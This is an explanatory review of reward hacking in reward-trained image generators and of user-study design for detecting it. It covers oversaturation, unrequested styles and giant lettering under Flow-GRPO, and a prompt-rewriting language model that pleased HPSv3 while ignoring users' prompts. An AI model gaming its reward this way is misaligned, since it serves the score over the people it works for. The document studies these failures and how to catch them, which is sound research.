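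### When tiny differences in score drive the training

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the generator FLUX.1-dev with Flow-GRPO. With HPSv2 as the reward, the score kept rising, but the images became severely oversaturated at around step 160. With UnifiedReward, the score also kept rising while the images grew unnaturally dark. The researchers identified both failures by looking at sample images.

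Wang and colleagues attribute it partly to the way Flow-GRPO grades pictures within a group, which lets trivial differences in reward count as much as large ones. Rewards of 0.300, 0.301 and 0.302 give the same grades, called advantages, as rewards of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 (−1.22, 0 and 1.22). They call the first case an "illusory advantage" because such small differences may mean nothing.

Small errors in the reward then matter much more. If an error adds 0.002 to the middle picture's score, its advantage in the closely spaced group rises from 0 to 1.07, the highest in the group. In the widely spaced group, it rises only to 0.004. HPSv2's scores varied less within a group than UnifiedReward's, and the HPSv2 run failed sooner, which fits this explanation.

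Wang and colleagues' remedy, Pref-GRPO, replaces scores with win rates. A vision-language judge compares every pair of pictures in a group, and each picture's reward is the share of its comparisons it wins. They argue that this removes the illusory advantage by spreading the rewards between 0 and 1.

This explanation seems incomplete because the method still divides by the standard deviation. With three pictures and no ties, the win rates are 0, 0.5 and 1, and the advantages are again −1.22, 0 and 1.22. A trivial difference between pictures therefore has as much effect as before if the judge picks a winner.

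Win rates limit the effect of outliers. If seven pictures have nearly the same score and an eighth scores far higher, the eighth has an advantage of about 2.6 when the reward is the score, but only 1.5 when it is the win rate. A picture that exploits an error in the reward could easily be such an outlier. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues converted UnifiedReward's own scores into win rates and found much less drift towards dark images. This is good evidence that ranking helps, but it may help because it limits outliers.

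Amplified errors must also share a direction to produce a steady drift. Random errors would favour a bright picture in one group and a dark one in the next, and would mostly cancel over many groups. But if a reward model always scores saturated pictures slightly too high, every group pushes the generator towards more saturation.

A test of Pref-GRPO supports this distinction. Wang and colleagues reversed a random 10% of the judge's decisions during training and measured the effect on UniGenBench, a benchmark they built with 600 prompts. For each picture, Gemini 2.5 Pro checks between one and five details of the prompt. The reversals lowered the generator's score only slightly, from 69.46 to 67.92, still well above the base model's 61.30.

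### Reward hacking as an adversarial attack

Kim and Sim, in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, propose another way that training can find a reward model's errors. They compare reward hacking to adversarial attacks, in which changes too small for people to notice make a classifier mislabel an image. An attacker can find these changes by following the classifier's gradient. Gradient-based training follows the reward model's gradient, so it may find changes that raise the score without improving the picture.

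If this account is right, the danger should be greatest where small changes to an image cause large changes in score. Kim and Sim define the sharpness of a reward r as

sharpness = average of [r(x) − lowest r within distance ρ of x]

where x is a generated image. Finding the lowest nearby score exactly would be slow, so they take a single step of length ρ in the direction in which the score falls fastest. If the gradient has a length of 5 and the step is 0.01, the score drops by about 0.05. With a gradient of length 0.5, it drops by about 0.005.

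One study trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 and tracked image sharpness alongside two held-out scores, PickScore and ImageReward. Sharpness had a correlation of −0.802 with PickScore and −0.669 with ImageReward, so both scores tended to be lower when the images were sharper. This pattern is suggestive, but two quantities that both drift during a training run will correlate even if neither affects the other.

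An experiment that changes the sharpness is more convincing. Kim and Sim trained on the lowest score near each image instead of the image's own score, and made the training robust to small changes in the generator's weights. The table shows results on prompts from the HPSv2 benchmark for AlignProp, a method that sends the reward's gradient back through the denoising steps.

| Generator | HPSv2.1 (trained) | PickScore | ImageReward |
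|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| Ordinary AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| AlignProp with flattened reward | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |

Flattening the reward raised both held-out scores, and it raised the trained score far more than ordinary training did, so it can't have worked simply by holding training back. The ordinary run seems to have been poor at optimising HPSv2.1 as well as prone to exploiting it, and some of the gain may come from better optimisation.

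In the ordinary run, one held-out score, PickScore, fell while the other, ImageReward, rose. A researcher who had plotted only ImageReward would have found no sign of hacking. Kim and Sim acknowledge that evaluating one reward model with others is meaningful only if the models have different weaknesses.

### Keeping the generator close to its base model

A KL penalty limits how far training can move the generator. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) writes the objective of penalised training as

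average of [reward − β × sum over denoising steps of KL(trained generator ‖ base model)]

where β sets the strength of the penalty. With the randomness that Flow-GRPO adds, each generator's next denoising step follows a bell curve. If both curves have the standard deviation σ, the KL divergence for that step is the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ². With a σ of 0.5 and means that differ by 0.1, it is 0.02. Doubling the difference quadruples the penalty, so small changes are cheap and large ones are expensive.

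Liu and colleagues found with GenEval that the penalty can preserve image quality without lowering the final reward. Their training curves show the same for PickScore and for the accuracy of text in the image, although the reward rose more slowly at first. They conclude that the penalty does more than stop training early, because stopping early would sacrifice some of the reward.

This result and the language-model experiments of Gao, Schulman and Hilton can both hold, although they seem to conflict. In those experiments, a KL penalty raised the proxy score reached at a given KL divergence but did not measurably raise the gold score at that divergence. A penalised model therefore needs less divergence to reach the same proxy score. If the penalised and unpenalised models are both past the peak of the gold curve, less divergence means a higher gold score.

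Stopping the unpenalised model at that smaller divergence would have given the same gold score with a lower proxy score. The penalty is therefore better than early stopping only if the extra proxy score is useful. A higher GenEval score is useful in itself because it usually means more pictures have the right objects, counts and colours, but a higher PickScore is useful only if people like the pictures more.

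### A fault that appears late

A reward that looks safe in a short training run can fail in a longer one. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a reward model that scores latents, the compressed representations that a diffusion model works in before converting the result into pixels. Training a generator on this reward model took about half as much memory as training on HPSv3. They did not train the generator on PickScore, which they used as a separate check.

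In 150 steps of ReFL training on SD3.5-M, the new reward and PickScore rose together, with no obvious hacking. A longer run with a faster variant of Flow-GRPO also began well, but PickScore later stalled or declined. By step 780, the generator sometimes added people who weren't in the prompt, and it tended to use an anime or illustrated style unless the prompt specified realism. The researchers noticed that their reward model tended to score pictures with people higher, which would explain the added people.

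The trained reward levelled off or fluctuated during this decline instead of continuing to rise, so someone waiting for the two curves to move in opposite directions might have missed the problem. The PickScore curve was a useful warning, but the researchers had to look at the images to identify the problem.

A developer could use such a curve to decide when to stop training, by keeping the copy of the generator with the highest PickScore. This may well produce a better generator, but that copy's PickScore will tend to overstate its quality, so the developer would need another score to check it.

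Liu, Yang and colleagues report that a KL penalty, limits on the size of each update and continued training on the original denoising task all delayed the hacking. This fits the view that such measures slow reward hacking more than they prevent it.

### When the held-out scores share the error

The failures described so far were found because a held-out score fell or someone looked at the images. But held-out scores can also rise with the optimised score while the images get worse. The table shows how Wang and colleagues' trained generators scored on measures not used in their training. PickScore, ImageReward and Aesthetic Score measure preference or attractiveness, while UniGenBench and GenEval measure how well the images follow the prompt.

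| FLUX.1-dev trained on | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic Score | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 22.42 | 1.27 | 6.13 | 61.30 | 62.92 |
| HPSv2 | 22.62 | 1.34 | 6.20 | 58.77 | 59.31 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP | 22.61 | 1.30 | 6.25 | 61.81 | 64.85 |
| UnifiedReward | 22.88 | 1.38 | 6.31 | 63.62 | 67.28 |
| Pref-GRPO's win rates | 23.02 | 1.44 | 6.52 | 69.46 | 70.53 |

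Training on HPSv2 produced oversaturated sample images, yet all three quality scores rose and only the two prompt-following benchmarks fell. The largest drop within UniGenBench was in following the requested style, from 83.90 to 75.20, as expected if the generator had started applying the same saturated look to every prompt.

For UnifiedReward, all five measures rose even though the sample images had drifted towards a dark style. Some of that rise may reflect better prompt following, even as the pictures became too dark. But a researcher relying on these measures would not have noticed the change in style. The scores cover only one trained model from each run, so they don't show whether the measures would have fallen with longer training.

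Reward models can share errors even if they weren't built from the same starting network, as HPSv2 and PickScore were. Aesthetic Score, for example, uses CLIP features, as those two do. The training images for all three come from similar generators, so all of them may miss a fault that was rare in those images. The models were also trained on human judgements, and if people tend to pick the more vivid of two pictures at a glance, several datasets will contain that preference.

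In *Follow-Your-Preference*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found signs of such a shared error in inpainting, where a model fills in a missing part of an image. They trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a preferred image more probable and a rejected one less probable, relative to the base model. For each prompt they generated 16 candidates, scored them with a reward model, and used the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as the preferred and rejected images.

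With HPSv2 as the reward model, using more training data or choosing from more candidates raised the scores from HPSv2, PickScore, ImageReward and Aesthetic Score. GPT-4 also rated structure and fidelity to the prompt, and those ratings fell significantly as scaling continued. The four reward models' scores alone would have suggested that the extra data was still helping.

HPSv3 starts from a different network than HPSv2 but seems to share part of its error. In the main comparison, HPSv3 rated the inpainting model BrushNet at 5.98 after training on HPSv2's choices and 5.75 after training on PickScore's. GPT-4 rated the PickScore-trained version higher, at 82.7 against 79.9. A score that uses a different network is therefore not necessarily independent.

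Shen and colleagues also compared sample images. Training on HPSv2 produced bright, vividly coloured, highly detailed images, while training on PickScore produced dimmer, plainer ones. This makes it surprising that PickScore kept rising in the HPSv2 runs. The two reward models may differ on brightness but share other biases, so a clear difference in the images they reward doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent.

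The same bias can improve one generator's images and lead to reward hacking in another. BrushNet's images were already vibrant, and training on HPSv2 made them look overdone. A second inpainting model, FLUX.1 Fill, produced plainer images, and GPT-4 rated it highest after training on HPSv2, ahead of the versions trained on every other reward model.

After training on the averaged rankings of all nine reward models in the study, BrushNet received a rating of 82.2 from GPT-4, far better than with HPSv2 alone and close to the result with PickScore alone. Averaging can cancel opposite biases, such as favouring bright images and favouring dim ones, but not a bias that all the models share. These comparisons also use GPT-4's ratings as the standard, and Shen and colleagues describe their fairness as an assumption. The ratings are another proxy, though they probably have less in common with the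 CLIP-based scores.

Vision-language judges can disagree sharply with reward models. Lim and Gandelsman (2026), in *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models*, left the generator unchanged and trained a language model to rewrite the prompt, with different wording for different denoising steps. With FLUX.1-dev as the generator and HPSv3 as the reward, HPSv3 scored the resulting images above the default ones 67.5% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash judged both images against the user's original prompt and preferred the one made with rewritten prompts only 12.5% of the time.

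The images were often attractive but no longer showed what the user had asked for. HPSv3 has a bias that would encourage this. For a prompt that asked for a black-and-white film look, it scored a colour image at 10.95 and a black-and-white one at 9.28. Since the generator's weights never changed, the individual images may have looked normal, and a check that didn't use the prompt could have missed the failure.

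Lim and Gandelsman also trained the language model to write negative prompts, which list things to avoid, using Gemini's judgements as the reward. The resulting FLUX.1-dev images won 62.3% of comparisons when judged by Gemini but only 35% when scored by HPSv3. The training may have exploited an error in Gemini's judgements, or HPSv3 may have given lower scores to images that were actually better. The win rates don't show which happened, but asking people to compare the same images could.

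## How the design of a user study changes its result

People's judgments of a generator's images depend on what they are asked, which images they see, who the raters are and how long they look. Some of these design choices can make a generator that has hacked its reward look like an improvement, and readers can allow for that only if the paper describes the study.

### What papers report

Otani, Togashi and colleagues surveyed 37 text-to-image papers, most of them from 2017 to 2022, in *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*. Only 20 of the papers included a human evaluation. Of those, 18 gave the number of samples, 11 gave the number of raters, and 4 gave the number of ratings per sample. None reported how well the raters agreed with one another.

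A more recent survey, *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), covers 284 conference papers from 2024 and 2025 on text generation, where human evaluation has a longer history. Of these papers, 46% reported agreement, only 9% reported statistics such as confidence intervals, and none had calculated in advance how large a sample they needed. The median study had three raters and 170 samples.

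Several image papers report agreement between raters, but each uses a different measure. *KnowVis* (2026) gives a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72, and *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) gives correlations between twelve student volunteers. *GENFIG1* (2026) gives a Kendall's tau of 0.50, which means that, ignoring ties, two experts put about three-quarters of image pairs in the same order. *Generative AI for Visualizing Highway Construction Hazards Through Synthetic Images* (2026) gives the average gap between two reviewers' ratings. These figures aren't comparable. For example, if one rater always scores images exactly one point higher than another, their ratings correlate perfectly but never match.

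### Measuring agreement

Two people who click at random will still choose the same image in half of all pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects the agreement between two raters for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of pairs they agree on, and p_e is the share they would agree on by chance, given how often each picks each model. If they agree on 70% of pairs and each picks the post-trained model half the time, p_e is 0.5 and kappa is 0.4. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the rate expected by chance.

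Kappa can be low even when raters usually agree, if one model wins almost every comparison. If both raters pick the post-trained model 90% of the time, they would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of pairs by chance. If they actually agree on 85%, kappa is only 0.17, but that is not a reason to distrust such a strong preference for one model.

Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of raters and for rating scales as well as choices:

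α = 1 − D_o / D_e

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the average disagreement between ratings of the same image and D_e is the average disagreement between ratings from the whole study, regardless of image. Disagreement is often measured as the squared difference between ratings. If D_o is 0.5 and D_e is 2, alpha is 0.75. If the same raters then judge images of similar quality, and D_e falls to 0.8, alpha drops to about 0.38 even though the raters are as careful as before. A base model and its post-trained version often produce images this similar, so we should expect a modest alpha when people compare them.

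Mei and colleagues point out that low agreement among raters can come from unclear instructions or from real differences in taste. Low agreement is more worrying when the question has a right answer, such as whether a hand has six fingers.

### The question

The result of a user study can depend heavily on which quality the raters are asked to judge. In *Alchemist*, Startsev, Ustyuzhanin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five generators on 3,350 carefully selected images, using ordinary training on examples with no reward. Three expert raters then compared each tuned generator with its base model on 500 prompts. For the largest generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the tuned version won 62% of comparisons on aesthetic quality and 72% on richness of detail, but 49% on match to the prompt and only 41% on freedom from defects.

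All four results come from the same pairs of images. Asking raters only about looks would have shown a clear improvement, while asking only about defects would have shown damage. The held-out ImageReward score rose from 1.01 to 1.12, in line with the answers about looks. If raters answer a single question about overall preference, each decides how much defects matter, and the result doesn't show what they decided.

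*Finding the Subjective Truth* (Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen, 2024), a much larger study, also separated its questions. It used the annotation company Rapidata to collect over two million votes on four generators. For each vote, a rater compared two images and answered one of three questions: which they preferred, which was more plausible and had "fewer odd or impossible-looking things", or which better reflected the caption. The table gives Bradley–Terry scores, scaled so that each row sums to 100.

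| Question | Flux.1 | DALL-E 3 | Midjourney | Stable Diffusion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 29.86 | 24.17 | 23.98 | 21.99 |
| Plausibility | 29.61 | 22.92 | 23.37 | 24.09 |
| Match to caption | 27.36 | 26.76 | 24.48 | 21.40 |

Stable Diffusion came last on preference and on match to the caption but second on plausibility. In this version of the formula, one generator's chance of beating another is its score divided by the sum of the two scores. Stable Diffusion would beat DALL-E 3 in 47.6% of comparisons on preference and 51.2% on plausibility, a small change that reverses their order. Because of a technical error, Stable Diffusion's images for 19 of the 282 prompts were bland or senseless, which probably reduced its votes.

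The wording of a rating task also affects how much raters agree. Otani and colleagues tried two versions of a five-point rating task on 200 images. The first asked about general quality and used generic labels. The second asked whether the image looked AI-generated or real, and described what each rating for prompt match meant. The second version raised alpha, which measures agreement between raters, from 0.18 to 0.39 for realism and from 0.07 to 0.26 for prompt match.

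### Whether raters see the prompt

Rapidata's raters saw the caption only when judging how well an image matched it. Hiding the caption from the other raters' questions keeps the preference question simple, but an attractive image that doesn't match the prompt can then win. That would favour a generator that has learned in training to ignore parts of the prompt, as happened in Lim and Gandelsman's experiment with rewritten prompts.

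*DynT2I-Eval* (2026) shows raters the prompt with every question. When they judge how well an image matches the prompt, they also get a checklist of the prompt's details and an instruction to ignore style. This seems the better design for detecting reward hacking, because raters can see drift from the prompt when they vote on preference, and the study also measures that drift separately. This design takes longer, and raters may skim long prompts.

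### Ratings, checklists and side-by-side choices

*Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* (Wiles, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the form of the task changes which generator ranks highest. The study collected about 108,000 human judgements of how well images from four generators matched their prompts. It used four annotation templates: raters scored the match on a scale, judged it word by word, answered yes/no questions derived from the prompt, or chose the better of two images.

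The table shows average scores on 1,000 prompts from existing collections. The researchers converted the results of the first three templates to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Generator | Rating scale | Word by word | Yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Muse | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Imagen | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.84 |

Stable Diffusion 1.5 is almost level with the winner on two templates but clearly last on the third. Raters agreed unusually little when scoring its images on the scale (an alpha of 0.36) but agreed well when judging them word by word (0.66), so noise alone doesn't explain the difference.

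The choice of prompts mattered too. On a second set of 1,000 prompts, written to test particular skills such as counting and rendering text, Muse came first and Stable Diffusion 1.5 last on all three templates. Some apparent differences were too small to trust. SDXL has the best average in every column of the table, but it and Muse performed similarly in a significance test.

Side-by-side choices agreed only partly with the other three templates. Comparing two images' scores on any one of those templates predicted the side-by-side winner about 70% of the time, even on prompts the researchers had selected because raters agreed about them. Raters also agreed with each other less when judging side by side, with an alpha below 0.5 for 6 of the 12 comparisons. Wiles and colleagues conclude that the side-by-side template is less reliable. Agreement may also have been lower because alpha falls when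 images are close in quality, as two good images shown side by side often are.

Two images can both deserve a 4 on a rating scale even if nearly everyone would prefer one of them. Otani and colleagues chose ratings anyway, because side-by-side results depend on the other model in the comparison and become hard to interpret once that model is obsolete. This dependence is less of a problem for detecting reward hacking, since the natural comparison is with the base model, which stays the same.

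### Marking defects

Raters seem to agree more about defects when they mark them on the image than when they give the image a score. In *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* (Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues, 2026), six raters with postgraduate training in computer vision or machine learning judged images for 30 prompts that often produce visible faults. When they rated each image from 1 to 5, alpha was 0.39. When they painted over the faulty regions and the painted share of the image became the score, alpha was 0.82.

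The researchers also counted images on which two raters differed by at least 40% of the scale. These made up 62% of images with ratings and none with painting. This comparison exaggerates the improvement, because with painting two raters would have to differ by 40% of the whole picture's area, and a malformed hand covers far less than that. The higher alpha is better evidence of agreement. It shows that raters marked similar amounts of each image, though they could still have missed faults.

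*EvalMuse-40K* (Han, Fan and colleagues, 2024) had raters choose faults from a list instead of marking them with a brush. The list covered structural problems in people, animals and objects, and for people it included whether the problem was in the face, hands or limbs. A list is quicker to fill in, and it shows which kind of fault has become more common.

### Ties and majority votes

Rapidata's raters had to choose an image, while Startsev and colleagues' raters could declare a tie. Without that option, people who see no difference may guess, which pulls the win rate towards 50%, or choose based on something superficial, such as brighter colours. Choosing brighter images would favour a generator trained on a reward model that scores bright colours highly.

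A model's win rate depends on how the study counts ties. Suppose the post-trained model wins 30 of 100 comparisons, loses 20 and ties 50. Its win rate is 60% without the ties, 55% if each tie counts as half a win, and 30% as a share of all comparisons. A paper should therefore report the numbers of wins, losses and ties. If the reward has risen a lot but most comparisons are ties, the training has probably stopped improving the images.

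Counting majority votes instead of individual votes can raise a model's win rate even when people's preferences are the same. If each of three raters independently has a 60% chance of picking the post-trained image in every pair, that image wins 60% of individual votes but about 65% of majority votes. If the raters always agree and prefer the post-trained image for 60% of prompts, both win rates are 60%.

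### One image or a set, and how closely people look

Arabzadeh, Diaz and He (2024), in *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation*, note that most preference tests compare single images, although image generators often show people a grid of several. They found that automated metrics agreed better with people's choices between grids when they took variety into account. Raters who see a grid of images from one prompt can notice if a generator has lost its variety.

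Showing images in a grid makes each one smaller. In a three-by-three grid that takes up the space of one picture, each image is a third as wide, so a badly drawn hand is easier to miss. Phones also shrink images. If a phone shows a 1,024-pixel-wide image at a width of 350 pixels, a hand that was 60 pixels across shrinks to about 20. Image size often differs between studies, and Otani and colleagues note that some papers even showed different models' images at different resolutions.

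Rapidata's raters answered up to three preference or plausibility questions per session in mobile apps. Sessions averaged 12.5 seconds, or about four seconds per question when there were three. The company delayed people who answered too quickly and mixed in test questions with obvious answers. These checks can screen out inattentive raters, but not attentive ones who miss a small fault. Short viewing probably helps generators whose images make a good first impression, including reward-trained ones that produce vivid colours but malformed details. But HYPE's face generators ranked in the same order with and without a time limit, so short viewing doesn't always distort the result.

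### Which prompts and which samples

Results from one set of prompts may not carry over to another. In Otani and colleagues' study, people rated the generator GLIDE last of four for match to the prompt on COCO captions, but second on DrawBench, a set of deliberately difficult prompts. The DrawBench ranking may be noise, because the differences between the bottom three were not significant. Agreement between raters on match to the prompt also fell from 0.48 on COCO to 0.19 on DrawBench, so images made from difficult prompts are harder to judge.

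To test for reward hacking, a study should use prompts from outside the training set that cover ordinary use, where an unrequested style would be unwelcome. A set of only fantasy scenes could hide a drift towards illustration.

The way researchers select samples can distort the result more than any other design choice. Suppose two generators are equally good, but a researcher picks the best of four images from one and takes a single random image from the other. Each of the five images is equally likely to be the best, so the first generator wins 80% of comparisons. Researchers can prevent this by fixing the random seeds beforehand and using the first image from each generator.

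Picking the best of several saved copies of a generator causes a milder version of the same problem. Startsev and colleagues avoided it by using 128 prompts to choose a copy and 500 others for the final comparison.

### Who the raters are

Otani and colleagues ran the same rating task with differently screened workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing platform. Workers screened only for age and experience rated the realism of Stable Diffusion's images 3.81 out of 5 on average and that of real photographs 4.78, a gap of about 1. Workers with Amazon's "Masters" qualification rated the images 2.65 and the photographs 4.58, a gap of about 2. The Masters also agreed with each other more about realism, with an alpha of 0.53 compared with 0.11. They took about twice as long over each task, so the result doesn't show whether time or skill made the difference.

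Careless raters therefore make different images look alike. In a pairwise study, if a share c of votes is random and the win rate among the other votes is w, the observed win rate is

0.5c + (1 − c)w

If w, the share of careful votes that favor a model, is 60% and 30% of all votes are random, the study would find 57%. It would then need about twice as many votes to distinguish the result from an even split. Random votes can therefore hide a decline in image quality as well as an improvement.

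Experts notice more faults, but a handful of them may not share ordinary users' tastes. Using members of the research team as raters adds another risk, because they may recognise their own model's images. *IMPLICIT-Bench* recruited its twelve raters from the researchers' own group, but hid which kind of prompt produced each image and randomised the order.

Raters lack the knowledge to answer some questions. When Eldesokey and colleagues asked whether images showed particular landmarks, artistic styles or named subjects, raters answered "unsure" 63% of the time. Showing three reference pictures beside each image reduced that to 2.5%. Fatigue also affects ratings, so *Q-Eval-100K* (2025) limited raters to 30 items at a time, followed by a compulsory half-hour break.

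### How many comparisons

With 100 independent comparisons, the 95% margin of error on a win rate near 50% is about ±10 percentage points. If the post-trained model wins 60 and loses 40, the p-value is about 0.057, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. This means that if people had no preference, a result at least this lopsided in either direction would happen about 5.7% of the time.

The number of comparisons needed to detect a true win rate w is approximately

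n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(w(1 − w))) / (w − 0.5)]²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real difference, at 80%.

| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | about 4,900 |
| 55% | about 780 |
| 60% | about 190 |
| 65% | about 85 |

A pairwise study with 170 comparisons, the median sample size in Mei and colleagues' survey, has 80% power only if the true win rate is about 61% or higher. Detecting a win rate half as far from 50% with the same power takes roughly four times as many comparisons.

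Small studies also exaggerate the differences they do find. A study of 100 comparisons needs at least 61 wins to reach significance. If the true win rate is 55%, that happens only about 13% of the time. The studies that reach significance, which are more likely to appear in papers, therefore report win rates of 61% or more.

### Why many votes on few prompts count for less

These calculations assume that votes are independent, but votes on the same prompt usually aren't. If the base model happened to generate a good picture of a cat and the post-trained model a bad one, fifty people who see that pair will mostly agree on which picture is better, but their votes are little evidence of which model is better.

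If m people vote on each prompt and any two votes on the same prompt have a correlation of ρ, each prompt is worth

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent votes. With a ρ of 0.2, 1,000 votes spread over 20 prompts are worth about 93 independent votes. Spread over 500 prompts, they are worth about 830. However many people vote, one prompt can never be worth more than 1/ρ votes, which is five in this example.

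Correlation between votes reduces precision even in a study with two million votes. For each prompt, Rapidata compared four images from each generator and collected 26 votes on every pair of images, so each pair of generators received 416 votes per prompt, or about 117,000 over 282 prompts. If those votes were independent, the standard error would be about 0.15 percentage points. If the correlation between votes on the same prompt (ρ) were 0.2, they would give only as much precision as about 1,400 independent votes, and the standard error would be 1.3 points. Stable Diffusion's 51.2% of votes against DALL-E 3 on plausibility would then be consistent with no difference. The true correlation may be lower, because the four images per generator differ.

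Otani and colleagues measured the effect of the number of prompts by repeatedly drawing smaller samples from 1,000 COCO captions and recalculating each generator's average rating. With few prompts, the ranking of the four generators often changed by chance. They report in one place that a stable ranking took more than 100 prompts and in another that it took more than 500. Their generators differed a lot, with average realism between 1.77 and 3.09 out of 5, so a closer comparison, such as between a base model and its post-trained version, would probably need more prompts.

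A researcher can account for the dependence between votes on the same prompt by resampling whole prompts. A program randomly draws as many prompts as the study used, allowing repeats, keeps all the votes on each one, and recalculates the win rate. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the win rates form a 95% confidence interval. The same method works for raters, because each person's consistent habits make their votes related too.

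Extra votes per prompt are still useful for studying individual images. When Otani and colleagues collected 60 ratings for each of 26 images and sampled a few ratings at a time, Stable Diffusion's images sometimes seemed to match their captions better than the real photographs did. For comparing generators on a fixed budget, though, it is usually better to collect votes on new prompts.

### A protocol for detecting reward hacking

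A user study that tests for reward hacking should compare several stages of training. Researchers could save three copies of the generator, A, B and C, after a third, two-thirds and all of the rise in reward. Raters would then compare the base model with A, A with B, B with C, and the base model with C.

Suppose model A beats the base model 65% of the time, model B beats A 55% of the time, and model C beats B only 42% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, C should still beat the base model about 62% of the time. A study that compared only C with the base model would miss the over-optimisation that made C worse than B.

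For each prompt, all four generators should produce one image each, starting from the same noise and using the same settings. Starting from the same noise removes one source of chance differences, unless training has changed a generator so much that the same noise gives an unrelated picture. It also prevents anyone from picking the better samples.

A different group of people should answer each question, because someone who has just spent an hour looking for extra fingers will no longer choose between images as an ordinary user would.

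| Question | What raters see | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Two images and the prompt | Choose one or declare a tie |
| Defects | One full-size image, with zoom and a minimum viewing time | Mark each faulty region and its type |
| Match to prompt | One image and a checklist from the prompt | Answer yes, no or unsure for each detail |
| Variety | Two grids of images from the same prompt | Choose the more varied grid or declare a tie |

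Researchers should hide which model made each image, randomise the left-right order, and include a few test questions with obvious answers. They should also have three people independently judge about 100 of the prompts and calculate agreement before anyone discusses the results, as *KnowVis* did. Han and colleagues collected extra ratings when three raters differed by two points or more. The extra ratings make the averages more stable, but calculating agreement only after adding them could overstate how much the raters agreed.

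Researchers should fix the sample size in advance. Running four comparisons raises the chance of a false positive, so a cautious researcher would test each at the 1.25% level instead of 5%. Detecting a 55% win rate with 80% power then takes about 1,110 votes per comparison. With one vote per prompt, the study needs 1,110 prompts and 4,440 preference votes in total, far fewer than the roughly 700,000 that Rapidata collected for each question. The same images would be enough to detect a rise from 10% to 15% in the share with a visible defect, which takes about 690 images from each model at the 5% level.

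Fixing the number of votes in advance also stops researchers from collecting more until the result looks right. If they test at the 5% level after every tenth of the votes and stop at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 19%. For the same reason, they should decide beforehand which prompts to use, how to treat ties and when to exclude raters. The paper should describe all of these choices, how the researchers recruited the raters and what experience the raters had, as *Towards Better User Studies in Computer Graphics and Vision* (2022) recommends.

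To show that quality has stalled, researchers need more than a non-significant result. They need to state beforehand how small a gain they would count as no improvement, then check that the confidence interval excludes anything larger. With 1,110 votes, the 95% margin is about ±3 points. If C wins 50% of its comparisons with B, the data are hard to reconcile with a true win rate of 55%, so the last third of the rise in reward brought little or no visible improvement. With 100 votes, the same result would be compatible with a true win rate anywhere from 40% to 60%.

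## User studies of models trained on rewards

Researchers who propose a new way of training on rewards often finish with a small user study. The clearest results come from rewards for legible text, because people can check the score by reading the words in the image.

### A reward for legible text

The usual reward for this task comes from an optical character recognition (OCR) program, which reads the words in a picture and compares them with the words requested in the prompt. In *GDRO*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained FLUX.1-dev on this reward using two methods, Flow-GRPO and their own GDRO. GDRO generates and scores 16 pictures per prompt before training, then trains the generator to rank those pictures as the reward does.

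The model trained with Flow-GRPO learned to write in large, upright letters. In one example, the GDRO picture had the right words at a slant, and the OCR program scored it 0.50 out of 1. The Flow-GRPO picture scored 1.0, with lettering so big that it crowded out the rest of the scene. In another example, the Flow-GRPO model turned a map into a giant banner with no map features.

Twenty-one people compared 20 sets of four images. Each set had one image from the base model, one from GDRO, and one from each of two Flow-GRPO checkpoints. Participants chose the best image for text accuracy, match to the prompt and overall quality, or declared the three trained models tied. The table shows how the 420 votes on each question were divided.

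| Model | OCR reward | Text accuracy | Match to prompt | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.58 | 1.9% | 26.7% | 33.1% |
| GDRO | 0.87 | 5.5% | 33.1% | 33.8% |
| Flow-GRPO, earlier copy | 0.87 | 3.8% | 16.9% | 17.9% |
| Flow-GRPO, later copy | 0.95 | 6.2% | 9.5% | 8.1% |
| Tie | | 82.6% | 13.8% | 7.1% |

Most votes on text accuracy were ties, so raising the text-accuracy reward from 0.87 to 0.95 made little visible difference to accuracy. As the reward rose between those scores, Flow-GRPO's share of the quality votes fell by more than half. GDRO reached 0.87 without losing quality votes to the base model, so a generator can earn a reward of 0.87 without drawing giant letters.

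Even with only twenty prompts, the gap between the base model and the later copy is probably too large to be chance, but the gap between the two copies could more easily be chance. Raters picked one winner out of four, so similar pictures split the vote. If the GDRO and base pictures often looked alike, the base model would beat Flow-GRPO by more in a direct comparison than these vote shares suggest.

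### The corrected score

Asking people about every saved copy of a generator would be slow, so Wang, Chen and colleagues built an automatic substitute. It combines the OCR reward r with u, the average of three ratings from UnifiedReward (match to the prompt, coherence and style, each from 1 to 5):

corrected score = r(u − 3) + 0.2

They subtract 3 because u mostly falls between 3 and 4, and they add 0.2 only to make the charts easier to draw. The base model has an r of 0.584 and a u of 3.426, so its corrected score is 0.449. Flow-GRPO's corrected score is 0.548 at a reward of 0.87 and 0.481 at a reward of 0.95, so it falls as the reward rises. GDRO has the best corrected score, which the paper gives as 0.570, although the published ratings work out to 0.565.

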